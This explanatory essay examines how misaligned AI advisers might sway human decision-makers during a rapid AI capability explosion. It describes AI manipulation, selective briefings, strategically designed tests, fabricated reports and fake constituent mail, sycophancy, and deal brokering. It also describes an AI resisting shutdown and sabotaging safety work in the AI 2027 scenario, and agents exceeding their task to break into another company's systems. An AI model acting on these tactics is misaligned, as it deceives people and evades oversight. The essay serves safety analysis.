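# How AI systems might gain influence over human decision-makers during a rapid capability explosion

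## What is a capability explosion, and which human decisions would still steer it?

A capability explosion, or intelligence explosion, is a sharp acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI systems doing AI research, that compresses years of advances into months or less. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which could then do the same. This was speculation for decades, but researchers now study it quantitatively because AI companies have started delegating their own research to their AI systems.

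People would keep formal authority during a capability explosion. Company leaders would decide whether to train the next model, legislators whether to restrict it, heads of government whether to negotiate with rivals, and voters whom to elect. An AI that could influence these decisions might gain a great deal of power without using force. Its opportunity to do so would depend partly on how fast events moved.

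### The feedback loop

The fullest recent analysis is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). The team includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. The paper describes a loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. It concentrates on software (algorithms, data, code) because a software improvement can speed up further research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

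AI systems could supply far more research labor than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ. OpenAI alone can generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of some 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow that the number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

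A thousand times more researchers will not make progress a thousand times faster, since they duplicate each other's work and the easy ideas go first. A quantity that economists call the returns to research effort, r, captures the balance. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for research effort. The model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much progress extra effort buys and β how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves; r is λ divided by β. Once AI does all the research, effort grows in step with software quality, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, doublings arrive at equal intervals. Above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, for as long as r stays there. Physical limits must eventually pull it back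 down.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the underlying figures and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Their first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. The second then takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth around two weeks. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster than today, so a year's worth at the present pace would take about five weeks.

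That result depends heavily on r, which is poorly known. For two of the three subfields, the 90% intervals reach below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better ideas may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, which would make them too low. The 17 months begin only at full automation, which no company has reached.

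Diminishing returns are one of four frictions in the analysis, and the only one that r measures. Of the other three, the most contested is compute, the supply of processing power. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell whether experiments must grow that way. Chan and colleagues group training data with compute, noting that the stock of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace past 2028. In mathematics and coding, though, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers.

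Tasks that are hard to automate could also slow a capability explosion. If one step in the work still needs a person, that person sets the pace. In theoretical models, fast enough automation could overcome this limit, but there is little evidence about which tasks will remain hard to automate. Slow processes are another obstacle, especially training runs, which can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Developers can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but it is unclear how much progress they could make that way.

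### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. A more telling measure is the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. Counts of code are a weak guide to productivity. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. People's impressions of their own speed are also a weak guide. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed users of AI tools, the median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, and METR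 gave reasons to doubt even the gain in value.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year before, at least on well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. They found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration over the next year. However, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR judged that AI could not yet make major, fully autonomous contributions to the most important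 parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated doubling could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figure is therefore a judgement by people who saw more than they could publish, which makes it stronger evidence than a company's own claim but much weaker than a result outsiders can check.

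In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the assessment, taken at face value, implies a larger gain in the researchers' own work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute growth has not sped up, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If those matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times because ideas have meanwhile become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times. The squaring comes from a very simple economic model, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

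None of this settles whether an explosion will follow. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), one of Chan's co-authors, argues that the assessment strongly supports the conclusion that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderately supports the conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling without a compute shortage refutes the strictest version of the compute objection, but compute could still limit progress later. Davidson thinks the explosion "could go either way", which seems the right reading of the evidence. Even without a runaway, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and he doubts that society could handle that much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's model Claude leads the company's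 research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. These dates are uncertain because Todd extrapolates from one company's internal figures.

### The decisions that stay with people

Chan and colleagues see three kinds of risk in a capability explosion. First, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than society can adapt. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but someone would still have to manufacture the vaccines and give them to people one by one. Second, oversight could weaken, leaving people less able to understand what AI systems do and to correct, restrict or stop them. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity test went beyond their assigned task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which gave some idea of how this could happen. Third, checks on power could erode,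 because they work only while no one can vastly out-think everyone else. One threat of this kind is "targeted persuasion of key decision-makers" by whoever has privileged access to the best systems.

Whether these risks come about would turn on a fairly short list of choices:

- Whether to keep using a model that has behaved suspiciously. Company leaders decide this, on the advice of their safety staff, and withdrawing the model may cost them the very system that does their research.
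- How much autonomy to grant it. Executives and research managers settle this inside companies, officials inside government agencies, and military commanders in operations. Often nobody takes one big decision; the autonomy accumulates through small permissions.
- Whether to regulate. Legislators pass the laws and officials write and enforce the detailed rules. The public weighs in through elections and opinion.
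- Whether to pause. A company can stop by itself or a government can order it to. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, on the grounds that a lone halt would merely change who leads.
- Whether to sign a treaty. Heads of government and their diplomats negotiate, and legislatures usually have to ratify. Much depends on whether each side believes it could catch the other cheating.

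Even with written rules, people must judge whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and the company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, reading the policy alongside METR's assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had passed the company's early-warning threshold. Informed and well-meaning people disagreed about Anthropic's position even after having months to consider it.

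### Why speed weakens judgement

Decision-makers would have less time in an explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the past century happening ten times as fast, as in the worked example above. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

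Faster AI progress would change more than the dates of events, because human thought and many institutions would not speed up with it. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US drug regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of an advisory meeting. If AI progressed ten times faster, it would advance as much during that notice period as it now does in five months, and as much during a two-year legislative term as it now does in twenty years.

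Human expertise would also decline, because people who stop doing the research lose both the opportunity and the skill to spot errors in it, as Chan and colleagues warn. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are already getting harder to measure. An executive or minister with little time and few independent experts to consult will naturally ask an AI to explain the situation, and the AI may well give the best explanation available. AI could help by speeding up safety research or improving the advice governments get, but using AI systems reliably to oversee other AI systems remains an unsolved problem.

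The danger is clearest when the adviser is a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Such an AI need not be hostile. It might only aim to keep running or to get a project finished. A more ordinary fault is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Suppose a chief executive who badly hopes that a model is safe asks the model whether it is. A sycophantic model offers reassurance to please the executive, and a misaligned one might offer the same reassurance to stay in use, so the executive couldn't tell from the answer which kind of model gave it.

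Persuasion means changing what people believe, want or do through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. An AI that shows a minister an honest estimate of how many people would die if a pause delayed new medicines is persuading without manipulating. If it invents the estimate, or makes up a deadline so that the minister has no time to consult anyone else, it is manipulating. Many cases fall in between, such as a briefing that contains only true sentences but leaves out the inconvenient findings. Even a perfectly enforced ban on manipulation would leave a misaligned AI free to argue honestly for whatever suited its goals.

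## How could an AI sway people who are free to ignore it?

People with formal authority can ignore an AI's advice. A minister can leave a briefing unread, and a chief executive can overrule the company's own model. Without force, an AI would have to get them to choose what it wanted. It could do this in several ways, most of which human advisers, lobbyists and party whips already use.

Cody Rushing's essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) gives an example that combines nearly all of them. A misaligned AI tries to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The AI makes the accusation directly, in its usual helpful tone. Over the following month, the chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think-tank report fabricated by the AI has compelling graphs of how often the adviser's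 foreign-policy suggestions went wrong. Angry emails, some from real constituents and some synthetic, arrive about an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence against the accusation, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments available.

Rushing is writing about AIs like those in the forecast *AI 2027*, which outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold. The essay also assumes a bad case, in which the AI is trying hard to make people believe particular falsehoods and nobody has taken precautions. Rushing claims that under those conditions the AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, like dropping a trusted colleague. He doesn't expect it to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and doubts that it would need to.

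### Trust earned by good advice

In the example, the AI once raised concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the politician dismissed them. The state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician's approval rating collapsed. The AI spent hours helping to limit the damage, and the politician learned from the episode to listen when it pushes back.

A politician can reasonably give more weight to an AI adviser that keeps being right, and on a complicated question the adviser's record may be all that a busy politician has to go on. But a good record is mainly evidence of competence. It is much weaker evidence of what the AI would do on the rare occasion when its goals conflicted with the politician's, because a misaligned AI would have every reason to give sound advice until then.

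Rushing argues that AI persuasion is unlike a salesman's pitch. A customer knows that the salesman is selling something. A politician regularly hears surprising claims from the AI, and most turn out to be true, so a misleading one doesn't stand out. The politician would have to stay suspicious through every decision to guard against an AI that needs to sway only a few.

But people can like an adviser without following its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would keep and how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. In the final sample of 572 people, participants preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither kind of advice changed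 what they did with the money. This is a reason to be wary of treating an AI's popularity as a measure of its influence. The experiment is a weak test of Rushing's argument, however, because that argument depends on months of useful help with questions that people find hard to judge alone, and most people can decide for themselves how generous to be.

### Choosing and summarising what a person sees

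Officials cannot read everything that reaches their office, so somebody has to select and shorten it. An AI that did this job could influence decisions without making a recommendation. If it condensed a 200-page safety assessment into one page for a minister, it would have to leave out almost everything, and the findings it put first would shape the discussion. The minister would have to read all 200 pages to check the selection.

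Even a single AI summary can measurably shift people's attitudes. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics. Some people saw an AI summary that stressed benefits, some saw one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary. Attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest shift. Support for related policies moved less, and only the summaries about harms had a statistically significant effect on it. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no detectable effect on policy support. The summaries about benefits had the most effect on people who knew little about the topic, which is worrying because ministers must often decide on matters that are new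 to them.

People may also fail to notice that an AI has influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews in an experiment with 278 people. Participants said they preferred the reviews written by other customers, but they often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them.

Neither experiment shows what these small effects would amount to over the thousands of pages that an official sees in a year. They could add up, or they could wear off as the official heard from other people. The experiments do show that a summary can sway people even when the underlying material is on the same page. An official who saw only the summary would have even less to correct it with.

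### True evidence, carefully chosen

In economic theory, a biased adviser can keep an advantage even over someone who knows about the bias and reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) demonstrates this with a prosecutor who sways a judge without ever lying to or fooling the judge.

A judge and a prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness, but must by law report the results fully and honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

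If there were no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, since any given defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation were perfect, the judge would convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that is deliberately imprecise in one direction. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, it points to innocence four times in seven and to guilt the other three. Out of 100 defendants, this happens:

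| The investigation points to | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Chance of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge works out the 50% with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(guilty | points to guilt) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

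At 50% the judge is indifferent, and in the model, an indifferent judge convicts. (With slightly fewer innocent people in the top row, the judge would prefer to convict.) So the judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

The prosecutor cannot win convictions in more than 60% of cases, because a rational judge's beliefs across all cases must average to the judge's initial belief. Here, a 50% chance of guilt in 60% of cases and a zero chance in the other 40% average to the original 30%. The prosecutor reaches this limit by providing just enough evidence for each conviction and confining all evidence of innocence to defendants whom the judge would have acquitted anyway.

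If the judge acquitted everyone, 70 of 100 verdicts would be correct. With the prosecutor's investigation, the judge is still right about 70 defendants, 30 of them guilty and 40 innocent. The investigation leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged, whereas a perfect one would have made every verdict correct. Because the judge loses nothing by listening to the prosecutor, the judge has no reason to stop.

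The same arithmetic applies to a decision about AI. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a new model is safe, and will approve it if further tests raise that to 50%. An AI that designed the tests could win approval 60% of the time, even if it reported every result truthfully. Half of the approved models would be unsafe.

A stricter standard helps a great deal. If the judge insisted on a 90% chance of guilt, the prosecutor could obtain convictions in at most 0.3 / 0.9, or a third, of cases. The extra convictions, compared with a perfect investigation, would fall from 30 in every 100 defendants to about three. In the AI example, officials who demanded strong evidence of safety would leave the test designer little room to sway them. Officials who accept "probably fine" as good enough, as people under time pressure often do, are easier to sway.

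The model makes strong assumptions. The prosecutor controls everything the judge learns, so a surprise witness could spoil the plan. Both start with the same beliefs, and the judge calculates perfectly. The prosecutor also has to commit to a design in advance and cannot fake the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this last condition is less restrictive than it looks. The outcome is the same if the prosecutor can hide results but not forge them, and the judge knows which investigation took place. Their example is a tobacco company that commissions outside studies of smoking. The company can limit how precise a study will be, even if the results would be hard to suppress.

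"Bayesian Persuasion" also proves that no way of communicating would get a rational judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. Real people are not rational in this sense. Some would overlook the prosecutor's motives and convict more often, and others would distrust the evidence and ignore it.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli asked in *Bayesian Persuasion?* (2022) whether this model could help people learn safely from AI advisers. Eric Neyman replied that it leaves out the harder half of the problem. Developers choose what to reward an AI for, so they could penalise it heavily for withholding information. Making sure the information is true is much harder, and the model assumes that it is.

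According to *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a theoretical paper, true data can sometimes lead a person from one mistaken belief about causes to another. But if y causes x, no selection of true data can leave "x causes y" as the only explanation that fits. Some of these deceptions work only on people who are unaware of the causes involved, which is a reason to keep some human experts who know the subject independently of the AI.

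### Staff, constituents and the media

A careful politician would also consult other sources. In Rushing's example this fails because the sources that seem to corroborate the accusation all trace back in some way to the same AI. The chief of staff uses it, and the think tank used it too.

The value of a second opinion depends on how independent it is of the first. If a politician's two advisers each get one question in ten wrong, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong only once in a hundred. If both take their answers from the same AI, they will both be wrong whenever it is, and the politician will feel more confident for having checked. This can happen simply because a whole office uses one product, even if the AI doesn't plan it.

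An AI could also sway decision-makers through constituents and journalists. Legislators pay attention to their mail partly because writing a letter takes effort, and an AI can write thousands. According to Rushing, an AI-generated Reddit post, supposedly by a whistleblower at a food-delivery company, has already fooled hundreds of thousands of people. A campaign like the one against the adviser depends more on coordination than on any single message, and that coordination would be harder to achieve. Each copy of the AI talks to a different person, and without a shared memory the copies might contradict one another, though Rushing thinks shared documents could serve as that memory.

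### Brokering deals

The politician in the cases so far gains nothing from being misled, but people can also benefit from being persuaded. In *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026), Damon Binder argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find an action that is in their interest and show them why. An AI could be much better than any person at finding actions that benefit both the other party and itself, and it would then need only true evidence to persuade them. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and expects even that bound to be well above human ability.

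Two parties can make only a limited number of useful deals with each other, so the most powerful persuader is a broker. Binder compares the broker to a market maker, a firm that buys shares from people who want to sell now and sells them later to people who want to buy. The firm keeps a small margin, and everyone involved is better off.

His main historical case is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate in the 1950s. The position carried almost no formal authority, and the previous two leaders had both lost their seats. Senators received their committee places largely by seniority, which left many of them on committees they cared little about. Johnson treated all 203 places as potential trades and persuaded senators to swap. They got places they valued more, and they knew that they owed these to Johnson and might not get the next favour if they displeased him. He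 went on to trade votes, campaign money and local projects. He accumulated immense power even though many senators disliked and distrusted him.

An AI that advised many officials could do this on a much larger scale. Suppose a legislator wants jobs in her district, an energy official wants approval for a power line, and an AI company wants lighter testing rules. Each of them tells the same AI what they need because they want its help. The AI proposes a package that gives all three what they asked for, and it can defend every part honestly, even though the lighter testing rules also suit the AI.

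Each participant might prefer that the AI not become so powerful. But anyone who refuses a deal gives up its whole benefit and barely slows the AI down, since the others will accept theirs. The most troubling part of Binder's argument is that better reasoning would not help, because the participants already understand their own situation and the harm comes from their combined choices.

Binder sees competition as a possible limit. Rival AIs would have to offer better terms and keep less for themselves, and a trustworthy AI could compare the offers on a person's behalf. He worries that a small lead would grow, because the AI with the most knowledge finds the best trades and can use the proceeds to learn more. That worry is speculative. Johnson's career also suggests that a broker's influence lasts only while people want what the broker can arrange. He dominated the Senate's business, but he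 couldn't rewrite its rules alone, and his colleagues could have chosen another leader.

### Emotional attachment

Some people would act on an AI's behalf because they had grown fond of it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, lists feelings that an AI could appeal to, including romantic love, religious awe, parental affection and the wish to feel intellectually superior. As evidence, it cites "AI psychosis", the informal name for delusions that some people develop during long conversations with chatbots. Some of these people have wrecked their lives for no gain. The author expects smarter models to affect more ordinary people too. That may be so, but the evidence is thin, and the author grants that the people affected today are probably more mentally ill than average.

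Attachment to an AI could affect a senior person's decisions even if that person never lost touch with reality. Abram Demski, in *abramdemski's Shortform*, worries that somebody at a leading AI company, perhaps in its leadership, could be "seduced by their AI". Demski starts from an unverified rumour about an unnamed person, which is no evidence that this has happened. But the rumour also says that colleagues keep quiet because exposure would cause a scandal, which is easy to believe of any large organisation. Attachment would do the most damage in the decision, described earlier, about whether to withdraw a model that has behaved suspiciously. An executive who saw the model as a friend would find innocent explanations for what it did.

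A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that a likeable AI, even one that isn't very clever, could attract several talented people who might never have worked together otherwise. They would start doing things for it, such as winning over a politician who normally avoids computers or discrediting the AI's critics. The same reader gives the main reason to doubt this, which is that the most useful recruits would be people like young engineers and security experts, who seem surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to an AI.

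### Outright deception

Evidence invented by an AI can already make its way into an official decision, as happened by accident in Britain. West Midlands Police used a claim that Microsoft's Copilot had made up to help justify a ban on supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv attending a match in Birmingham in November 2025. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, the chief constable repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force had used AI, then admitted it in a letter to MPs. In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a member of staff.

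Copilot misled the officers without planning to. Its claim looked like the rest of their intelligence material, and they passed it on. Rushing predicts that fabrication will become easier as people check less of what AI produces.

Lying is riskier for an AI than presenting true evidence selectively. One proven forgery could destroy trust that the AI had spent months building, but an adviser who leaves out an inconvenient finding can always say there wasn't room for it. A careful AI would probably lie seldom, and only where it mattered. Rushing suggests that it might hardly need to lie, since highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest would often be enough.

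### Would people resist?

One reader who replied to Rushing pointed out that human technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field or let their politics bias their advice. Politicians trust some of them too much and others too little, and democracies have survived. The reader expected AI advisers to cause about as much trouble as human ones, unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to the AIs on almost everything.

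Rushing argued that the limits that have made human advisers tolerable would not apply to a strong AI. A biased expert could influence only a few decision-makers, who still judged for themselves whether the expert was right and what the expert stood to gain. A strong AI would be both an adviser and an executive assistant. It would handle much of the information a leader uses to check its advice, and it could be doing the same for the leader's colleagues.

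The two ended up closer to agreement than they began. The reader accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs this capable, but thought it odd to call the problem persuasion, since so little of the argument depends on persuasive skill. That criticism is fair, and it affects how to test for the danger. An experiment that measures how far one conversation changes someone's mind could find a small effect even if the danger were large, because deference builds up over months as the AI keeps being right.

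The reader also doubted that developers would let their models speak freely about the biggest questions, such as whether the models are misaligned. Rushing agreed that developers would try to prevent this but was unsure they would succeed well enough. The decisions that matter may also be smaller than these questions. For example, a government could lose several sceptical advisers, though losing only one would not be a catastrophe.

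Self-interest might protect people better than expertise does. People are hard to convince of things they have an incentive not to believe, and the lottery players who kept to their own view of how to split £97 are a small example. Rushing replies that people have an incentive to believe a useful AI whatever the particular claim. An official who second-guesses every recommendation will work more slowly than a rival who doesn't. An AI can also present almost any request as good for the official's constituents and re-election.

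Persuasion works less well when acting on a claim would obviously and immediately hurt the listener. An AI would struggle to convince a chief executive to close the company. But a misaligned AI in a capability explosion would rarely need to ask for anything so unwelcome. It would want people to keep using it, give it more autonomy and avoid a pause, and company leaders already have commercial reasons to do all of that. Self-interest would make them easier to persuade, and would protect them mainly against an AI that wanted them to change course.

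The most hopeful objection is that somebody would expose the lie. The wronged adviser has good reason to protest, and a rival company's AI might spot the forged report. Exposure can work well. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an interface that named the AI's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's objective than those of people without the warnings. One participant in an earlier trial had felt the AI pushing but hadn't known how until the label appeared.

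The interface looked for emotionally manipulative tactics, such as flattery or false urgency. A calm, accurate briefing that omitted two findings would presumably give it much less to flag. Any warning also had to reach the user, and according to Rushing, corrections probably would not. The AI that filters a politician's messages could leave out the adviser's protest or summarise it uncharitably. Even if the protest got through, the politician would hear one argument against many. Rushing cites the tobacco executives who maintained for years that smoking was safe, although others were trying to correct them.

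Rival AIs might collude, or they might never see each other's work. They could also make honest mistakes, since AI systems can themselves be misled by selective truths, according to *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026). Even if one AI did accuse another, it is unclear how a politician who could not follow the technical details would respond. Some would stop trusting both, and Rushing expects them to lose ground to competitors who keep using AI. Others would pick a favourite. Rushing suggests some safeguards but thinks none clearly solves the problem.

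The police case supports both sides. The truth came out, and the chief constable is no longer in office. But the admission came in January 2026, about two months after the match. A delay that long would matter far more in a capability explosion, where exposure would have to come before the decision, or very soon after it, to be of much use.

### How good would the AI have to be?

Superhuman persuasion means persuasion clearly better than that of the best human politicians, diplomats or campaigners. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small margin would be enough. The essay grew out of an argument with a friend, who held that power is something like an efficient market, so if there were an easy way to get it, someone would already have used it. The friend also argued that a society that notices a new trick will push back, which software cannot do.

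The author replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over whole nations with only human abilities. An AI could choose a human proxy and help that person do the same, or support many proxies and then concentrate on those who made progress. The friend might answer that these men were lucky in their times, since Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance. But an AI could also wait for a crisis, and a period of rapid AI progress would probably bring many.

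These examples show that one person can gain that much power, but they are little help in estimating the odds because, as the author admits, most people with such ambitions fail. Supporting many proxies would improve the odds, but it would also produce many failures that other people could notice, which is consistent with the friend's argument.

The essay is more convincing about a smaller target, the head of an AI company. An AI might win over such a person fairly easily, because people in that position tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like everyone else, are biased towards things they helped create. The AI could then reach an enormous number of users through the company's products. This requires much less than winning over a nation, as Bonaparte did, although a chief executive still has a board, employees and regulators to deal with.

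One of the essay's readers gives the best reason to expect superhuman persuasion to come late. People who could persuade others have had more children for a very long time, so evolution has optimised the human mind for persuasion far more than for mathematics. AI should therefore overtake people in mathematics long before it does in persuasion. Practising persuasion is also slower, because a computer can check a proof almost at once, but it may take weeks to learn whether someone has really changed their mind. One could add that the same evolutionary pressure should have made people good at resisting persuasion.

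The reader was not sure of this, because language models already write good arguments for the US Supreme Court and do well on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Another reader objected that such a forum rewards careful, well-researched reasoning, a different skill from a cult leader's. More recent evidence counts against the evolutionary argument, at least for written conversation. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) summarises experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans.

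The evolutionary argument is strongest for charm, intimidation and reading faces. Humans did not evolve to read every document in a ministry, remember what each of a hundred senators wants, or advise a politician and the politician's whole staff at the same time. An AI with those advantages might need only ordinary human eloquence to sway people. But people would have to give it all of those jobs at once, and they could still decide not to.

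## How would influence through ordinary politics unfold?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, is the most detailed account of an AI gaining power by political means. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI employee, and Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows a fictional leading American company, OpenBrain, its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and a series of increasingly capable AIs named Agent-1 to Agent-5. It has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", and the team found the race ending more plausible.

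In that ending, a misaligned AI gains control by the political route, gradually building influence through advice, lobbying and trust inside existing institutions, and people approve nearly every step. In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the team wrote what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, and then filled in details that were each improbable. The details matter less than why people make each decision and how easily they could have decided otherwise.

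### From useful advice to a 6–4 vote

By June 2027 in the story, 250,000 copies of Agent-3 do most of OpenBrain's research, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. Managers also begin to ask Agent-3 how to allocate resources and handle the government. They are sceptical at first, but its short-term advice keeps turning out well. Agent-3 is sycophantic, though it isn't plotting anything. When staff ask about the AI race, it mentions some theoretical concerns and adds that current methods seem to be working, which is what they hope to hear.

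The managers wanted to stay ahead, and good advice helped them do it. Agent-3's record covered only short-term decisions, which they could check within weeks. They could have kept its influence from growing by refusing to trust it on questions that nobody could check, such as whether its successor would be safe. By then they also had fewer colleagues who might object. In May, a defence contract had required security clearances for everyone working on the models, and people sympathetic to AI safety had lost their jobs or their influence because they might leak.

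Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any human. It also understands that its goals differ from the company's. It wants to go on doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work and asks the company to go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

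In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The worried researchers tell the committee that relying on Agent-4 risks an AI takeover. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. After some quick fixes the warning signs disappear, though Agent-4 is still misaligned.

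Agent-4 hardly takes part in the debate. It has influence partly because it already runs the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily business, and stopping it would be expensive. The rest of its influence comes from the committee members' own desire to beat China, which the compromise lets them pursue while feeling careful.

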